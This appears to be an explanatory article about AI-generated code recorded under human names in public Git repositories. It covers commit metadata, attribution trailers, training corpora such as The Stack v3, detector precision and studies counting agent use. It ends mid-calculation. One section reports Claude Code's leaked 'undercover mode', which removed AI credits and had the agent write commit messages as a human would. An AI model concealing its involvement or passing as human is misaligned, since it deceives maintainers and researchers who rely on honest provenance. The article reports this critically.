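# AI-written code under human names in public repositories, and its effect on training data

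## How repositories record authorship and become training data

Programmers publish much of the world's open-source software on forges, websites such as GitHub and GitLab that host code repositories and the history of every change. AI now writes part of that code, either as suggestions that a programmer accepts while typing or through coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run tests and prepare changes from a task description. The history often names only the person who ran the tool. Builders of code models collect training data from these public repositories, and researchers use them to study how people program, so both take in AI-written code under human names, though nobody knows exactly how much.

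### What a commit stores

Suppose that a developer called Maya maintains a small library, and a user reports that it crashes on empty files. Maya gives the report to a coding agent and asks for a fix. The agent finds the fault, changes eleven lines in two files, writes a test, runs it, and then runs the command `git commit` in her terminal. She skims the result and pushes it to GitHub. Git, the version-control program on which GitHub and GitLab rest, stores the change as a commit along these lines:

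```
tree 1b61de42...
parent 4ccb6d7b...
author Maya <maya@example.com> 1759173425 -0400
committer Maya <maya@example.com> 1759173425 -0400

Fix crash on empty files
```

Maya and the layout come from an example in Git's documentation; the agent is an addition. A commit has five required parts: the ID of a "tree", which fixes the contents of every file at that moment; the ID of the parent commit (or commits); an author with a time; a committer with a time; and a message. The author and committer are usually the same person. They differ when, for example, a maintainer amends a contributor's commit, which keeps the original author and records the maintainer as committer. None of the five parts is specifically for recording the tool that produced the code.

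Git takes a commit's author name from the local configuration. It checks environment variables first, then the settings `author.name` and `user.name`, and finally the computer's login name. The `--author` option overrides all of these for a single commit. By convention the name is a personal one, but Git does not enforce any particular form, and the name "has no effect on authentication". Most people set it once and forget about it, so an agent that commits from a developer's terminal uses that developer's name by default, without anyone forging or hiding anything.

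When a commit credits an AI tool, it usually does so in a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message such as `Signed-off-by: Alice <alice@example.com>`. Some agents add a `Co-authored-by:` trailer with the product's name. Git recognises trailers by their format, does not check whether they are true, and has settings that add or replace them automatically. A developer can delete the trailer before committing, or afterwards with a single command, `git commit --amend`, which makes a new commit with the same parent and author but a new message. The old commit then survives only through a log on the developer's own machine, which Git does not share with the hosting service and whose entries expire. If the developer amends the commit before pushing it, the public history never contains the trailer.

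A cryptographic signature is harder to forge, but it doesn't prove who wrote the code. Maya generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and uploads the public one to her GitHub account. When she signs a commit, Git uses the private key to compute a signature from the commit's contents. GitHub checks the signature against the public key and, as GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains, marks the commit "Verified" if the check succeeds. The badge shows that someone or something with access to Maya's private key signed the commit. If she has set Git to sign every commit and the key is unlocked, the agent's commit gets the same badge as her own.

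The scheme's finer rules also concern identity. GitHub marks a signed commit only "Partially verified" when its author is not the committer and has turned on an optional setting called vigilant mode, because the committer's key does not guarantee the author's consent. GitHub signs commits made in its web editor with its own key. Commits merged with the "rebase and merge" button lose their verification, because GitHub creates a modified copy of each one and has no access to the committer's private key. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* recommends vigilant mode for increased confidence in "the identity attributed to your commits and tags", but does not cover who or what composed the code.

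(In research on AI-written code the bare word "signature" has a different meaning: any explicit trace of an AI tool in the record, such as a bot account, a trailer, a notice in the message or a telltale branch name.)

### Degrees of AI involvement

Maya's case is easy because the agent wrote everything. Plenty of real code is harder to attribute. A programmer accepts an editor's suggestion for the rest of the line she is typing. Another describes a function to a chatbot, pastes the answer into a file and renames the variables. An agent writes a complete change, and then people rework it. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of pull requests (proposals to merge commits into a project) by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In that study, 45.1% of the merged pull requests underwent further changes, including bug fixes and adjustments to fit project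 conventions.

In one dispute, the repository record could not settle whether code was AI-generated. A contributor to an open-source media player submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor reported using AI tools only for autocompletion. The commits carried no AI tool's signature, so a dataset that treats such commits as human work would label all 8,770 lines as human-written. That label may be correct. The size of the change makes it look doubtful, but size is weak evidence about any single case.

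A statement that some percentage of code is "AI-written" means little without a threshold and a unit. Suppose an agent writes a file of 100 lines and a person later rewrites 40 of them, leaving 60 written by the agent. The file is AI-written if the threshold is any AI involvement or more than half of the surviving lines, but not if it is nine in ten. The unit matters because a trailer covers a whole commit, however much of it a person typed, and a pull request can combine commits by an agent with commits by its human supervisor.

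Misattributed code is code that AI substantially wrote but whose repository record names only a human author. "Substantially" excludes a few accepted completions and includes an agent's change that somebody lightly edited. Much pasted and reworked chat output falls in a contested middle. Studies tend to draw the line based on what their data can show. Horikawa and colleagues count a commit as an agent's if it carries a signature they recognise, and as human if it carries none and does not come from a known bot. They state that this human label does not establish that a person worked without AI. In AIDev, a large dataset of pull requests by coding agents, 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled human contained explicit agent identifiers. Signature-based labels cannot identify agents that change code under the developer's own identity and leave no distinguishing marker, which Khosravani and Mockus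 (2026) call "silent" in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*.

### From repository to training corpus

A code model learns by predicting, piece by piece, the text of a huge collection of files called its training corpus. Most developers of code models never release theirs. The best-documented open example is The Stack, a family of datasets from the BigCode research collaboration. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, ranks it as the most influential resource for pre-training code models. The newest dataset in the family, *The Stack v3*, covers 224 million GitHub repositories as they stood in August 2025. It was built by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the company's account of the process shows roughly how Maya's fix would enter a training corpus.

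Hugging Face first assembled a list of repositories from public records of GitHub activity and the Software Heritage archive. It then downloaded the files on each repository's default branch at the latest commit, without the Git history. Next, a program searched for licence files and applied each licence to the files in the same part of the repository. Hugging Face kept files with a permissive licence or no detected licence, and dropped those under restrictive licences.

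The program then removes near-duplicate files, because programmers constantly copy each other's files. It splits each file into overlapping runs of five tokens (words or symbols) and estimates what fraction of the distinct runs in a pair of files appear in both. If the fraction is 0.7 or more, the files count as near-duplicates. The program keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates, preferring the repository with the most stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Quality filters then remove files that don't look like useful source code, and another model replaces names, e-mail addresses and passwords with placeholders. The resulting training set contains 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories, or about 4.9 trillion tokens.

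Each entry in the resulting dataset has a repository path, a commit ID, file paths, languages and detected licences, but no field for the author or AI origin. Hugging Face attributes the code to "GitHub users".

The crawler takes files without their history, so even if Maya's agent had credited itself in a commit trailer, the same eleven lines would have reached the corpus without that credit. The commit ID does lead back to the repository, so while the repository stays online, a determined user of the corpus could look up the history and trace each line to the commit that introduced it. But if somebody copies an agent's file into a more popular project, deduplication keeps the popular copy, whose history names the person who copied the file rather than the agent.

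Some corpora include commit history. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) distinguishes snapshot corpora like The Stack from "full-file history" corpora, which treat every past version of a file as a document, and "edit" corpora, which train on the change itself. CommitPack, for example, pairs the contents of a file before and after each of 57.7 million commits, and its builders selected commits partly by their messages. A model can be trained on a commit's trailer only if the corpus includes the commit message.

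Repository history is also repetitive. In Chopra's random sample of 306 repositories, a typical repository's history held the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. Deduplication across versions cut this to about two, but the widely used script he tested ignores dates when choosing which version to keep, and it kept the current version of only 40–52% of files. So if an agent wrote a draft and a person repaired it, the corpus may contain the draft, the repair, or both.

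Later corpora inherit these choices. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text for training general models, draws code from The Stack v2 and relies on that dataset's licence detection.

### How to read a detector's score

When a repository doesn't record whether AI wrote the code, the remaining evidence is the code itself and the commit message. A detector is a program that uses this evidence to estimate whether AI wrote an item. It scores each item and flags those above a threshold its user picks. Precision is the share of flagged items that are AI-written, and recall is the share of AI-written items that the detector flags. Both depend on the threshold, and precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the true share of AI-written items in the collection.

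Horikawa and colleagues hid the agents' signatures in a large set of commits and tested several detectors on what was left. Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits. The best detector, which weighs the words in the commit message and the changed code, had a precision of 0.332 and a recall of 0.497. In 10,000 commits at that rate, 590 would come from agents. The detector would flag 293 of them and miss 297. It would also flag about 590 human commits, about 6% of the 9,410, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

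If the detector kept catching half of the agents' commits and wrongly flagging 6% of the human ones, its precision would still swing widely with the base rate:

| Base rate | Agent commits in 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Human commits wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 621 | 7% |
| 5.9% | 590 | 293 | 590 | 33% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,485 | 313 | 89% |

A researcher who tests a detector on an even mix of AI-written and human-written code can report a precision near 90% with a tool that would mostly flag human-written code on a real code-hosting site.

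ROC AUC, the measure that papers quote most readily, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random AI-written item a higher score than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector in the example has a ROC AUC of 0.859, so it would correctly rank about 859 of 1,000 random pairs of one agent commit and one human commit. ROC AUC also does not depend on the base rate, which is why the same detector can have a ROC AUC of 0.859 and a precision of one in three on the same data.

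Misattributed code also makes the test less reliable. The test counts commits as "human" if they have no recognised signature, so some of the 590 apparent false alarms may be unsigned work by agents. If so, the true precision is higher than 0.332. The recall figure may not hold for unsigned code, because it comes from commits whose signatures the researchers removed, and people who leave no signature may use other tools or edit the code more.

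### AI-written code and the missing label

Discussions of this subject often mix two concerns. The first is that models trained on earlier models' output may pick up their errors or lose variety. This would be a concern even if all AI-written code were accurately labeled. The second is that, without labels, a team cannot tell which files came from AI, so it cannot count them, leave them out, give them less weight, or run a comparison to see whether they do any harm.

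Khosravani and Mockus give two separate reasons why detecting AI-written code matters. They warn of feedback loops in which generated code degrades the training data of future models, and they argue that without reliable detection, any study of the effects of AI tools mixes up human and machine contributions. Solving one problem may not solve the other. Better AI-written code would ease the concern about training data, but it wouldn't help a researcher studying how people program, since excellent code under the wrong name distorts the study as much as poor code does. Accurate labels would solve the researcher's problem, but model builders would still have to work out what to do with the labelled files.

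## How AI-written code ends up under a human name

Misattribution is often unintentional, as with Maya's commit. In other cases, somebody changed a setting, GitHub merged several people's work into one commit, or a developer or company wanted to hide the use of AI.

### Agents that use the developer's own Git

Some agents have their own GitHub accounts. Horikawa and colleagues identified GitHub Copilot's coding agent by the account `Copilot`, Cursor's by `cursoragent`, and Devin and Google Jules by a bot account each. Their rules list no account for Claude Code, because it normally works through the developer's. DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* explains that it runs ordinary Git commands on the user's machine with the user's Git configuration. The author field therefore holds the user's name, and the agent's only standard mark on the commit is a trailer such as `Co-Authored-By: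 Claude Opus 5.5`.

Horikawa and colleagues found about 170,000 agent commits from June 2025 to August 2026 in 1,226 repositories, and 83% of them were Claude Code's. Without the trailer, their rules would have missed all of the Claude Code commits. The researchers left out OpenAI's Codex because the same rules do not identify its commits.

A developer can put the agent in the author field instead. Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, gives settings that use Git's environment variables to record "Claude Code" as both author and committer. The settings make the record more accurate but also switch off the trailer, so a researcher who searches only for trailers will not find these commits.

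### Pasted and completed code

Suppose Maya had asked a chatbot in her browser for the fix and pasted the eleven lines into the files herself. Git records what the files contain, not how they were written, so the commit would look exactly like one she had typed. The same is true of a suggestion she accepts in her editor. An editor could in principle keep track of which code it suggested, since it supplies the suggestion and can make the commit, but a chatbot in a browser tab has no connection to the repository.

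This was probably the main route for several years. GitHub released a technical preview of Copilot, then a completion tool, on June 29, 2021, and the earliest agent pull request in AIDev dates from December 24, 2024. Horikawa and colleagues' data include 2,509,950 commits from the fifteen months before that pull request, all labeled human, although AI assistants were already in use. Some of those commits surely contain AI-written code, but it is impossible to tell how many from their signatures.

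### Trailers that users switch off or reword

Claude Code adds its trailer by default, but users can turn it off with one line in a settings file, `"attribution": false`. The programming blog VelvetShark gave that instruction in a guide updated in November 2026. Older versions of Claude Code used other keys. Users can also replace the trailer's text. An unofficial copy of the documentation by brewpirate gives the example `Co-Authored-By: AI`, from which a human reader can see that AI was involved, but which does not name Claude.

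Horikawa and colleagues identify Claude Code by searching commit messages for "Co-Authored-By: Claude". If Maya's agent made the same fix under four different configurations, that search would find it only once:

| Configuration | Author field | Trailer | Search finds it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Maya | `Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5` | Yes |
| Attribution off | Maya | None | No |
| Reworded | Maya | `Co-Authored-By: AI` | No |
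| Tietze's settings | Claude Code | None | No |

Two of the three misses are commits whose developers did disclose the AI's part. (A separate filter for known automation accounts might still catch the last one.)

Under the general rules for Claude Code's settings, which Anthropic documents, a value in a user's personal file applies to every project on that machine, so Maya could easily turn the trailer off for all of them at once. An organisation can deliver settings that its staff cannot override, so an employer could turn the trailer off, or keep it on, for everyone. A project can include a settings file in its repository, but each contributor can override it with a local file that Claude Code keeps out of commits. Normally, only the project's shared file becomes public, so an outsider who sees no trailer usually can't tell whether the developer used no agent or had turned attribution off.

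Other tools offer similar choices. Horikawa and colleagues note that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. Crush, another coding agent, adds a trailer and a "generated with" notice by default, and each can be turned off separately. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting in OpenAI's command-line agent that accepts any text or none and can vary with the kind of work. In Vaughan's example, Codex credits itself in automated pipelines but not in exploratory sessions. One developer can therefore use the same agent to produce commits with and without an AI credit.

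These switches undermine an assumption in some research. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7,786,771 commits with a Claude trailer, by 185,517 authors, on the premise that Claude Code adds one to every commit it produces. A search for the trailer finds only commits by people who kept the default setting, or something close to it. They may differ from people who turned it off, for example in where they work.

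### Signatures on pull requests, and squash merges

An agent's signature can also appear in the pull request but not in its commits. Claude Code has separate settings for the two, so Maya could keep the notice "Generated with Claude Code" in the pull request's description and drop the trailer from her commits. GitHub stores the description outside the Git history, so anyone who copies the repository gets the commits under her name without the notice.

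Codex is an example of this gap. *AgenTag* (2026), a study of how to tell which agent produced a pull request, searched the text of pull requests for the agents' names and found Codex's name in 83% of Codex's pull requests. Yet Horikawa and colleagues had to exclude Codex because they could not identify its individual commits. *AgenTag* found the agent's name in 98% of pull requests from both Copilot and Devin. The figure was 100% for Claude Code, but that result is circular because AIDev uses the trailer to identify Claude Code's pull requests.

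An agent's label on a pull request can also cover commits that a person wrote. If the agent makes one commit and Maya adds two of her own, a dataset that copies the pull request's label to each commit will list all three as the agent's. Commits that developers push straight to the main branch have no pull request to label.

Squash merging combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit, which has a single author field. Suppose the agent's commit has a trailer and Maya's two do not. If the maintainer keeps the original messages in the combined one, the trailer also covers Maya's lines. If he replaces them with a one-sentence summary, the agent is no longer credited for its lines. Even if the trailer survives, a study may exclude the commit. *Agentic Delegation* discarded 1.6 million commits that had no GitHub login for the author, and describes them as mostly bot commits and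 by-products of squash merges.

### "Undercover mode" in Claude Code

In one known case, a company built signature removal into its own agent. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally shipped Claude Code with a debugging file that led to the tool's source code of about 500,000 lines. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging the release. Developers who read the code found a feature called "undercover mode".

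Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that when Claude Code worked on public repositories, the mode removed Anthropic-specific names, including "Claude Code", so that the result looked entirely human-written. Kim (2026), the independent developer whose analysis the magazine quotes, adds that it also removed mentions of model codenames, internal Slack channels and internal repository names. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, from the maker of a competing tool, reports that the mode also dropped co-author lines, and that critics objected to an instruction to write commit messages "as a human developer would".

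The mode applied to Anthropic's own staff, who could force it on but not off. Kim found that the function does nothing in the version for outside users, so those users get the trailer unless they turn it off. Scientific American does not mention this limit, so its readers could easily conclude that Claude Code hides its involvement for everybody.

People disagreed about the mode's purpose. According to a code comment that Kim quotes, it has no off switch because this guards against leaks of model codenames. That is plausible, since the usual trailer names the model, and a commit made with an unreleased model could reveal its existence. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the mode may let Anthropic test unannounced models and work with undisclosed partners. Critics saw the mode as a way to conceal AI authorship from open-source projects.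 Kim accepts hiding codenames but objects to "having the AI actively pretend to be human".

Protecting codenames explains much of the list, but not all of it. "Claude Code" is the name of a public product, and a trailer that credited AI without naming the model would have revealed no secrets, so the mode removed more than secrecy required, whatever Anthropic intended. Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. The leaked code does not show how many public commits staff made this way, but the number is probably small compared with the number from outside users, because Anthropic's employees are a small fraction of the people who use Claude Code.

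### Reasons to stay silent

Many people who turn the trailer off may have nothing to hide. VelvetShark suggests that a developer may want to be the sole author of a personal project, or to keep an AI out of their GitHub contribution graph. It also mentions "contribution requirements at work", which is some evidence that employers' rules matter, but a blogger's list of possible reasons doesn't show how common any of them is.

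Distrust among reviewers is better documented, at least in individual cases. In the dispute over the media player open-tv, many users sided with the maintainer. A contributor who watched that exchange would have learned that suspicion of AI use alone can get a pull request rejected.

A project that bans AI-written code creates a stronger incentive to remove the trailer, because leaving it on gives maintainers grounds to reject a change they might otherwise accept. Rules that only require disclosure are milder, but they also disadvantage honest contributors if reviewers then treat their work more harshly. This is an inference from the rules, and one would need evidence from contributors to know how many of them remove trailers for this reason.

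Copyright is a more speculative motive for hiding AI use. The leak led people to ask whether Anthropic could enforce copyright in Claude Code. Kilo reports that AI-generated work does not automatically carry copyright under current US case law, and that the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny had said Claude Code wrote all of his recent contributions to its own codebase. A company in that position might prefer not to publish a commit-by-commit list of what AI wrote, because an opponent in court could use it. But the debate Kilo describes was about Anthropic's takedown notices, and Kilo gives no example of a developer who hid AI use to protect a copyright.

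Some incentives favour disclosure. Tietze, who advises engineering teams, recommends having Claude Code make separate commits, because the audit trail could help teams with the EU's AI Act.

### When VS Code credited Copilot for human work

The opposite error, crediting human-written code to AI, also occurs. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor` that adds a Copilot co-author trailer to commits with AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, Microsoft introduced it in version 1.110 in March 2026 with the default set to `off`. In April a Microsoft product manager submitted a pull request that changed only the default, from `off` to `all`. A colleague merged it without a release note.

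The editor then added `Co-authored-by: Copilot` even to commits developers had written entirely without Copilot. AI Beat (2026) reports that users who had disabled the editor's AI features still got the line. A discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, drew nearly five hundred comments, most of them unfavourable, and Microsoft reversed the change.

The exact dates are less clear. It's FOSS dates the merge to April 16 and AI Beat to April 15. AI Beat also places the new default in version 1.118, released on April 29, but Horikawa and colleagues count changes to the default in three consecutive releases, so no single version number covers the whole episode. The release notes in Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026), dated May 6, do not mention the setting or its reversal, but they do mention that new versions reach users gradually. Two developers who committed on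 the same day in late April or early May could therefore have had different defaults, and Git does not record the editor's version.

Horikawa and colleagues advise researchers to treat signature-based labels as a lower bound on agent activity. This advice is sound as long as the signatures are true, but for a few weeks in spring 2026, a count of Copilot trailers could include commits with no AI-written code. Horikawa and colleagues avoid this problem in their own count of Copilot's commits because they identify the agent by its account instead of a trailer.

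### The open-tv pull request

Sometimes nobody can settle who wrote the code, even when the people involved discuss it openly. In the open-tv case, they had only the contributor's word and 95 changed files without a signature. That record would look the same whether the code came from an agent with its trailer switched off, a programmer who accepted many completions, or one who typed nearly everything.

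Even if the contributor's account is completely accurate, it does not establish whether the code should be labeled as human-written. Autocompletion can mean finishing a line or writing a whole function, and the commits do not show how many of the 8,770 lines came from it. The human label is fair if autocompletion supplied a few hundred lines, but if it supplied most of them, the code is misattributed by any reasonable threshold.

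Better evidence might exist on the contributor's computer. Claude Code, for example, keeps its session history in a folder there. But the contributor would have to volunteer such files, and their absence would prove little, since people delete files and use more than one tool.

The maintainer closed the pull request, so its code stayed off open-tv's default branch. A corpus like The Stack v3, which copies only default branches, would not have collected the code from that repository.

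## Counts of code that declares its AI origin

A count of signatures would miss the open-tv pull request even if an agent had written every line of it. Such counts include only the AI use that a developer or a tool's default setting recorded. Even so, the results range from under 1% to over 40%, mainly because the counts use different units and repositories.

### Four kinds of trace

Khosravani and Mockus searched World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and many smaller forges. They sorted coding agents into four types by the trace each one leaves:

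- A bot account. The agent commits under its own name and e-mail address, as the open-source agent OpenHands does, and an exact search for the address finds its work.
- A signature in the commit message, such as Claude Code's trailer or the line "Generated by Replit" from the online coding service Replit.
- An altered author name. Aider, an agent that runs in the terminal, adds "(aider)" to the developer's own name in the author field.
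- A configuration file only. The project contains a file of settings or instructions for an agent, such as `copilot-instructions.md`, but the agent leaves almost no trace in the commits.

A search for one type of trace can miss nearly all of an agent's use. In the archive's December 2024 snapshot, only four projects had an Aider configuration file, yet the name search found 25,215 Aider commits by 355 developers. By contrast, 92,276 projects had GitHub Copilot's instruction file, but fewer than 0.5% of commits had a trace of Copilot.

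A configuration file shows that somebody set up an agent, which is weaker evidence than a signed commit. Khosravani and Mockus found that 63.6% of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in the April 2026 snapshot also had at least one commit with a Claude signature. In the rest, the developers may have stopped using the agent or turned off its trailer.

The census's best-known result concerns Claude Code. In the October 2025 snapshot, searching the author field for Anthropic's address found 28,154 commits. Adding a search of commit messages brought the total to 850,157, thirty times as many. This result mostly supports searching commit messages, although Khosravani and Mockus present it as a case for combining methods. Of the 28,154 commits, 21,971 also had a signature in the message, so a message search alone would have found about 99% of the total.

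The researchers also checked 495 matches by hand. All 184 bot-account matches were correct. For message signatures, 75% were correct in the October 2025 snapshot and 90.5% in the April 2026 one. Some author-name matches were people named Claude, and an early search for "codex" picked up commits about unrelated repositories with that word in their names, so the researchers narrowed it. If the 75% applied to Claude Code, its 2025 count would fall from 850,157 to about 640,000, but it may not apply because the sample mixed several agents. The total is a lower bound on Claude Code's commits only if the commits without a signature outnumber the false matches, which is very likely because users can easily turn the trailer off.

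### Commits and pull requests reveal different agents

The AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests that five AI agents made in 116,211 GitHub repositories from December 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI's Codex made 87% of them. Khosravani and Mockus found the opposite balance between Codex and Claude Code in their own census, which counts commits. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 commits in the census, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits.

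The census ran four months longer than AIDev, which exaggerates the difference for Claude Code but doesn't fully explain it. Over AIDev's period, the commit search found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, while AIDev found it in 1,915. AIDev missed 79% of the repositories that the commit search found. For Codex, the commit search found 37 of AIDev's 84,704 repositories.

Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how people use the tools. Codex and Cursor work in the cloud and deliver changes through pull requests, and squash merging then erases the credit. That is probably only part of the explanation, since some squash merges keep the trailers and Codex's commits lack a reliable marker. The two methods largely agree on Devin, which leaves its own identity on both commits and pull requests. Of its 4,747 repositories in AIDev, 3,657 also turned up in the commit search.

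Agents also appear to do different work depending on whether pull requests or direct commits are counted. New features made up 43.0% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev, against 29.4% of the human ones. Among direct commits, 55.4% of Claude Code's had bug-fixing words in their messages, against 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. Devin alone shows a similar shift from features to fixes, so differences between the tools may not fully explain it. Among Devin's changes whose titles or messages state a type, features made up 45% of pull requests but 21% of direct commits, while fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of direct commits. The two Devin samples come from different repositories, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

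### Counting projects

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, counted projects instead of changes. They searched 128,018 GitHub projects for the traces of coding agents, using rules they had developed earlier for more than 50 agents. As of February 21, 2026, 12.08% of the projects contained an agent's files. A further 11.51% had signed commits, which gives an estimated total of 22.20%, with a high estimate of 28.66%. (The sum works if the 11.51% refers to projects without the files: 11.51% of the remaining 87.92% is 10.12%, and 12.08% plus 10.12% is 22.20%.)

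More than half of the 22.20% comes from files. These figures therefore don't fit Khosravani and Mockus's description of this study, which they say tracks pull requests from bot accounts and misses agents known only by their configuration files.

A project counts as an adopter whether it has one instruction file or a thousand signed commits. Robbes and colleagues found that some projects used agents pervasively. They also found that young projects adopted agents more often, but otherwise large and mature projects did so about as often as small and immature ones.

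Khosravani and Mockus found at least one AI-attributed commit in 315,426 projects between December 2025 and April 2026. Dividing by the archive's 180 million repositories gives about 0.2%, roughly a hundredth of the 22% that Robbes and colleagues found at nearly the same time. The archive contains every repository its builders could find, including student exercises and projects abandoned long before coding agents existed, and this count leaves out configuration files. The 0.2% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of active projects that use agents, and the 22% would be an equally poor estimate for all the repositories on GitHub.

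### Widely used open-source projects

*Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, covers 15 important projects, chosen with a preference for those written in C. The projects received about 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026. Only dozens of these commits, under 1%, had an agent as author or an AI tool in a co-author trailer. Two projects accounted for 73% of those dozens, and almost half the projects had none. RedMonk concludes that less than 1% of the code was "inarguably written by machines", but it counted commits, which vary widely in length, rather than lines of code.

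The rate is higher in a larger group of projects, the 5,682 GitHub repositories that produce the most-depended-on packages in sixteen registries (the services from which programmers install libraries). The share of their commits with an explicit AI marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, and was 4.13% for the first half of 2026.

That count uses more kinds of marker than RedMonk's, including `Assisted-By:` trailers that name an AI tool, but the extra markers change the rate by only about half a percentage point. Most of the difference comes from the choice of projects. With only RedMonk's two markers and without merge commits, the rate is 3.57% in the larger group and 0.54% in RedMonk's fifteen projects.

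Almost all of the year's growth came from commits in which developers credited an AI assistant. Their share rose from 0.08% in August to 4.92% the following July, while the share with an agent as author went from 0.40% to 0.41%. A count based only on agents' accounts would have missed nearly all of the growth.

The rate of marked commits also varied widely between projects. About four in five active repositories had none all year, and ten repositories accounted for 40.8% of all marked commits. Packages for .NET, Microsoft's software platform, had a rate of 6.84%, but only 0.88% when Microsoft's own repositories were excluded.

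### GitHub's figure of more than 40%

GitHub published *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on activity on its site, on October 28. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports the main finding, that more than 40% of September's pull requests began with an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March.

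GitHub's definition is narrower than the headline figure suggests. The company counts pull requests whose first draft came from an agent it can detect, as Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. It does not measure lines of code, and it treats detected use as a minimum. A person may have rewritten most of the draft, and the pull request need not have been merged. The headline of *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) gives the 40% without a date, so a reader could easily take it for the whole year, although the share was less than half that in March.

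The 40% figure probably includes private repositories. EconoTimes reports that the activity totals in *Octoverse* "generally include public and private repositories", but does not say so specifically of the 40%. If the figure does include them, it covers a great deal of company code that a public crawl like The Stack v3 cannot collect, and is a poor guide to the share of AI-written code in public training data.

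The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many pull requests had no detected agent. The roughly 18 million with a detected agent in March were 17% of the total, which implies a total of about 108 million. The 110 million in September were at least 40%, which implies a total of at most 275 million. Pull requests with no detected agent would then have grown from about 90 million to at most 165 million in six months. New users and older kinds of bot may account for some of that growth, but agents that GitHub failed to detect are an obvious possible cause.

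### Why the shares cannot be compared directly

| Count | Unit | Denominator | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus, Claude Code | Commit | None; a total from over 180 million repositories | March–November 2025 | Author address or message signature | 850,157 |
| Khosravani and Mockus, all agents | Commit | Non-bot commits in projects with at least one AI commit | December 2025 to March 2026 | Bot account, message or author name | 1.6% to 6.7% |
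| Robbes and colleagues | Project | 128,018 GitHub projects | As of February 21, 2026 | Agent files and signed commits | 22.20–28.66% |
| AIDev | Pull request | None; a total for five agents | December 2024–July 2025 | Traces on pull requests | 932,791 |
| RedMonk | Commit | About 24,000 commits in 15 projects | January–June 2026 | Agent as author, or co-author trailer | Under 1% |
| Most-depended-on packages | Commit | Non-merge commits in 5,682 repositories | August 2025 to July 2026 | Four kinds of explicit marker | 0.48% to 5.32% |
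| *Octoverse*, as reported by EconoTimes | Pull request | All pull requests in the month, probably with private ones | March to September 2026 | First draft by an agent GitHub detects | 17% to over 40% |
| GitHub commit search | Commit | None; a total of search results | One week of March 2026 | Search for Claude Code's commits | About 2.6 million |

One project can produce several of these percentages. Suppose Maya's library has 1,000 functions and receives 100 commits in a year. People push 60 of the commits straight to the main branch, and the other 40 arrive in ten pull requests. An agent opens four of those pull requests, which contain 12 commits signed by the agent, and writes 30 of the functions. A survey of projects would count the library as an adopter. The agent opened 40% of the pull requests, made 12% of the commits and wrote 3% of the functions.

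Maintainers' habits also affect the count. If Maya squashes every pull request into one commit and keeps the trailers, the year's total falls from 100 commits to 70, four of them signed, and the agent's share drops from 12% to 6% although the code is identical. There is no fixed conversion between units because projects merge changes differently and the changes vary in size. Rojas reports, for example, that 87% of the pull requests that agents started changed more than one file, against 79% of the others.

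Commits and pull requests measure what people and agents add in a given month, but a training corpus usually contains the code that exists on one day, much of it older than any coding agent. Agents could therefore make a tenth of this year's commits and still account for far less than a tenth of the corpus. The share of functions written by AI is closer to what a model trains on, but estimates of it come from classifiers that examine the code itself, not from signatures.

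### The census and GitHub's search results

The table contains one conflict that different units cannot explain. GitHub's search returned about 2.6 million Claude Code commits for a single week of March 2026. Khosravani and Mockus found 886,122 from December 2025 to April 2026, an average of about 41,000 a week. The search figure is about 60 times that average. Even if all the commits they found had come from that one week, the search figure would be nearly three times as large.

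Forks, which are copies of a repository under another account, may explain a little of the gap, but not most of it. A search could list the same commit once for each copy, which would inflate its total, whereas Khosravani and Mockus removed forks before counting. For forks to explain the gap, the average Claude Code commit would have to appear in dozens of repositories, or in three under the most generous assumption. Most repositories have no forks, and a fork made before a commit contains it only if its owner updates the copy.

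Missing repositories are a better explanation. heise online's *GitHub*, from a German technology news site, puts the number of projects on GitHub in 2025 at 630 million, private ones included, which is 3.5 times the size of the archive. The archive also lacks many recent commits from repositories it does cover: Khosravani and Mockus put the missing share at 15–46% in one part of their analysis. A generous correction for both problems goes like this:

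1. Assume that half of the 886,122 commits date from March, which gives about 100,000 a week.
2. Multiply by 3.5 for missing repositories, as if all 630 million were public.
3. Divide by 0.54 to allow for 46% of commits being absent.

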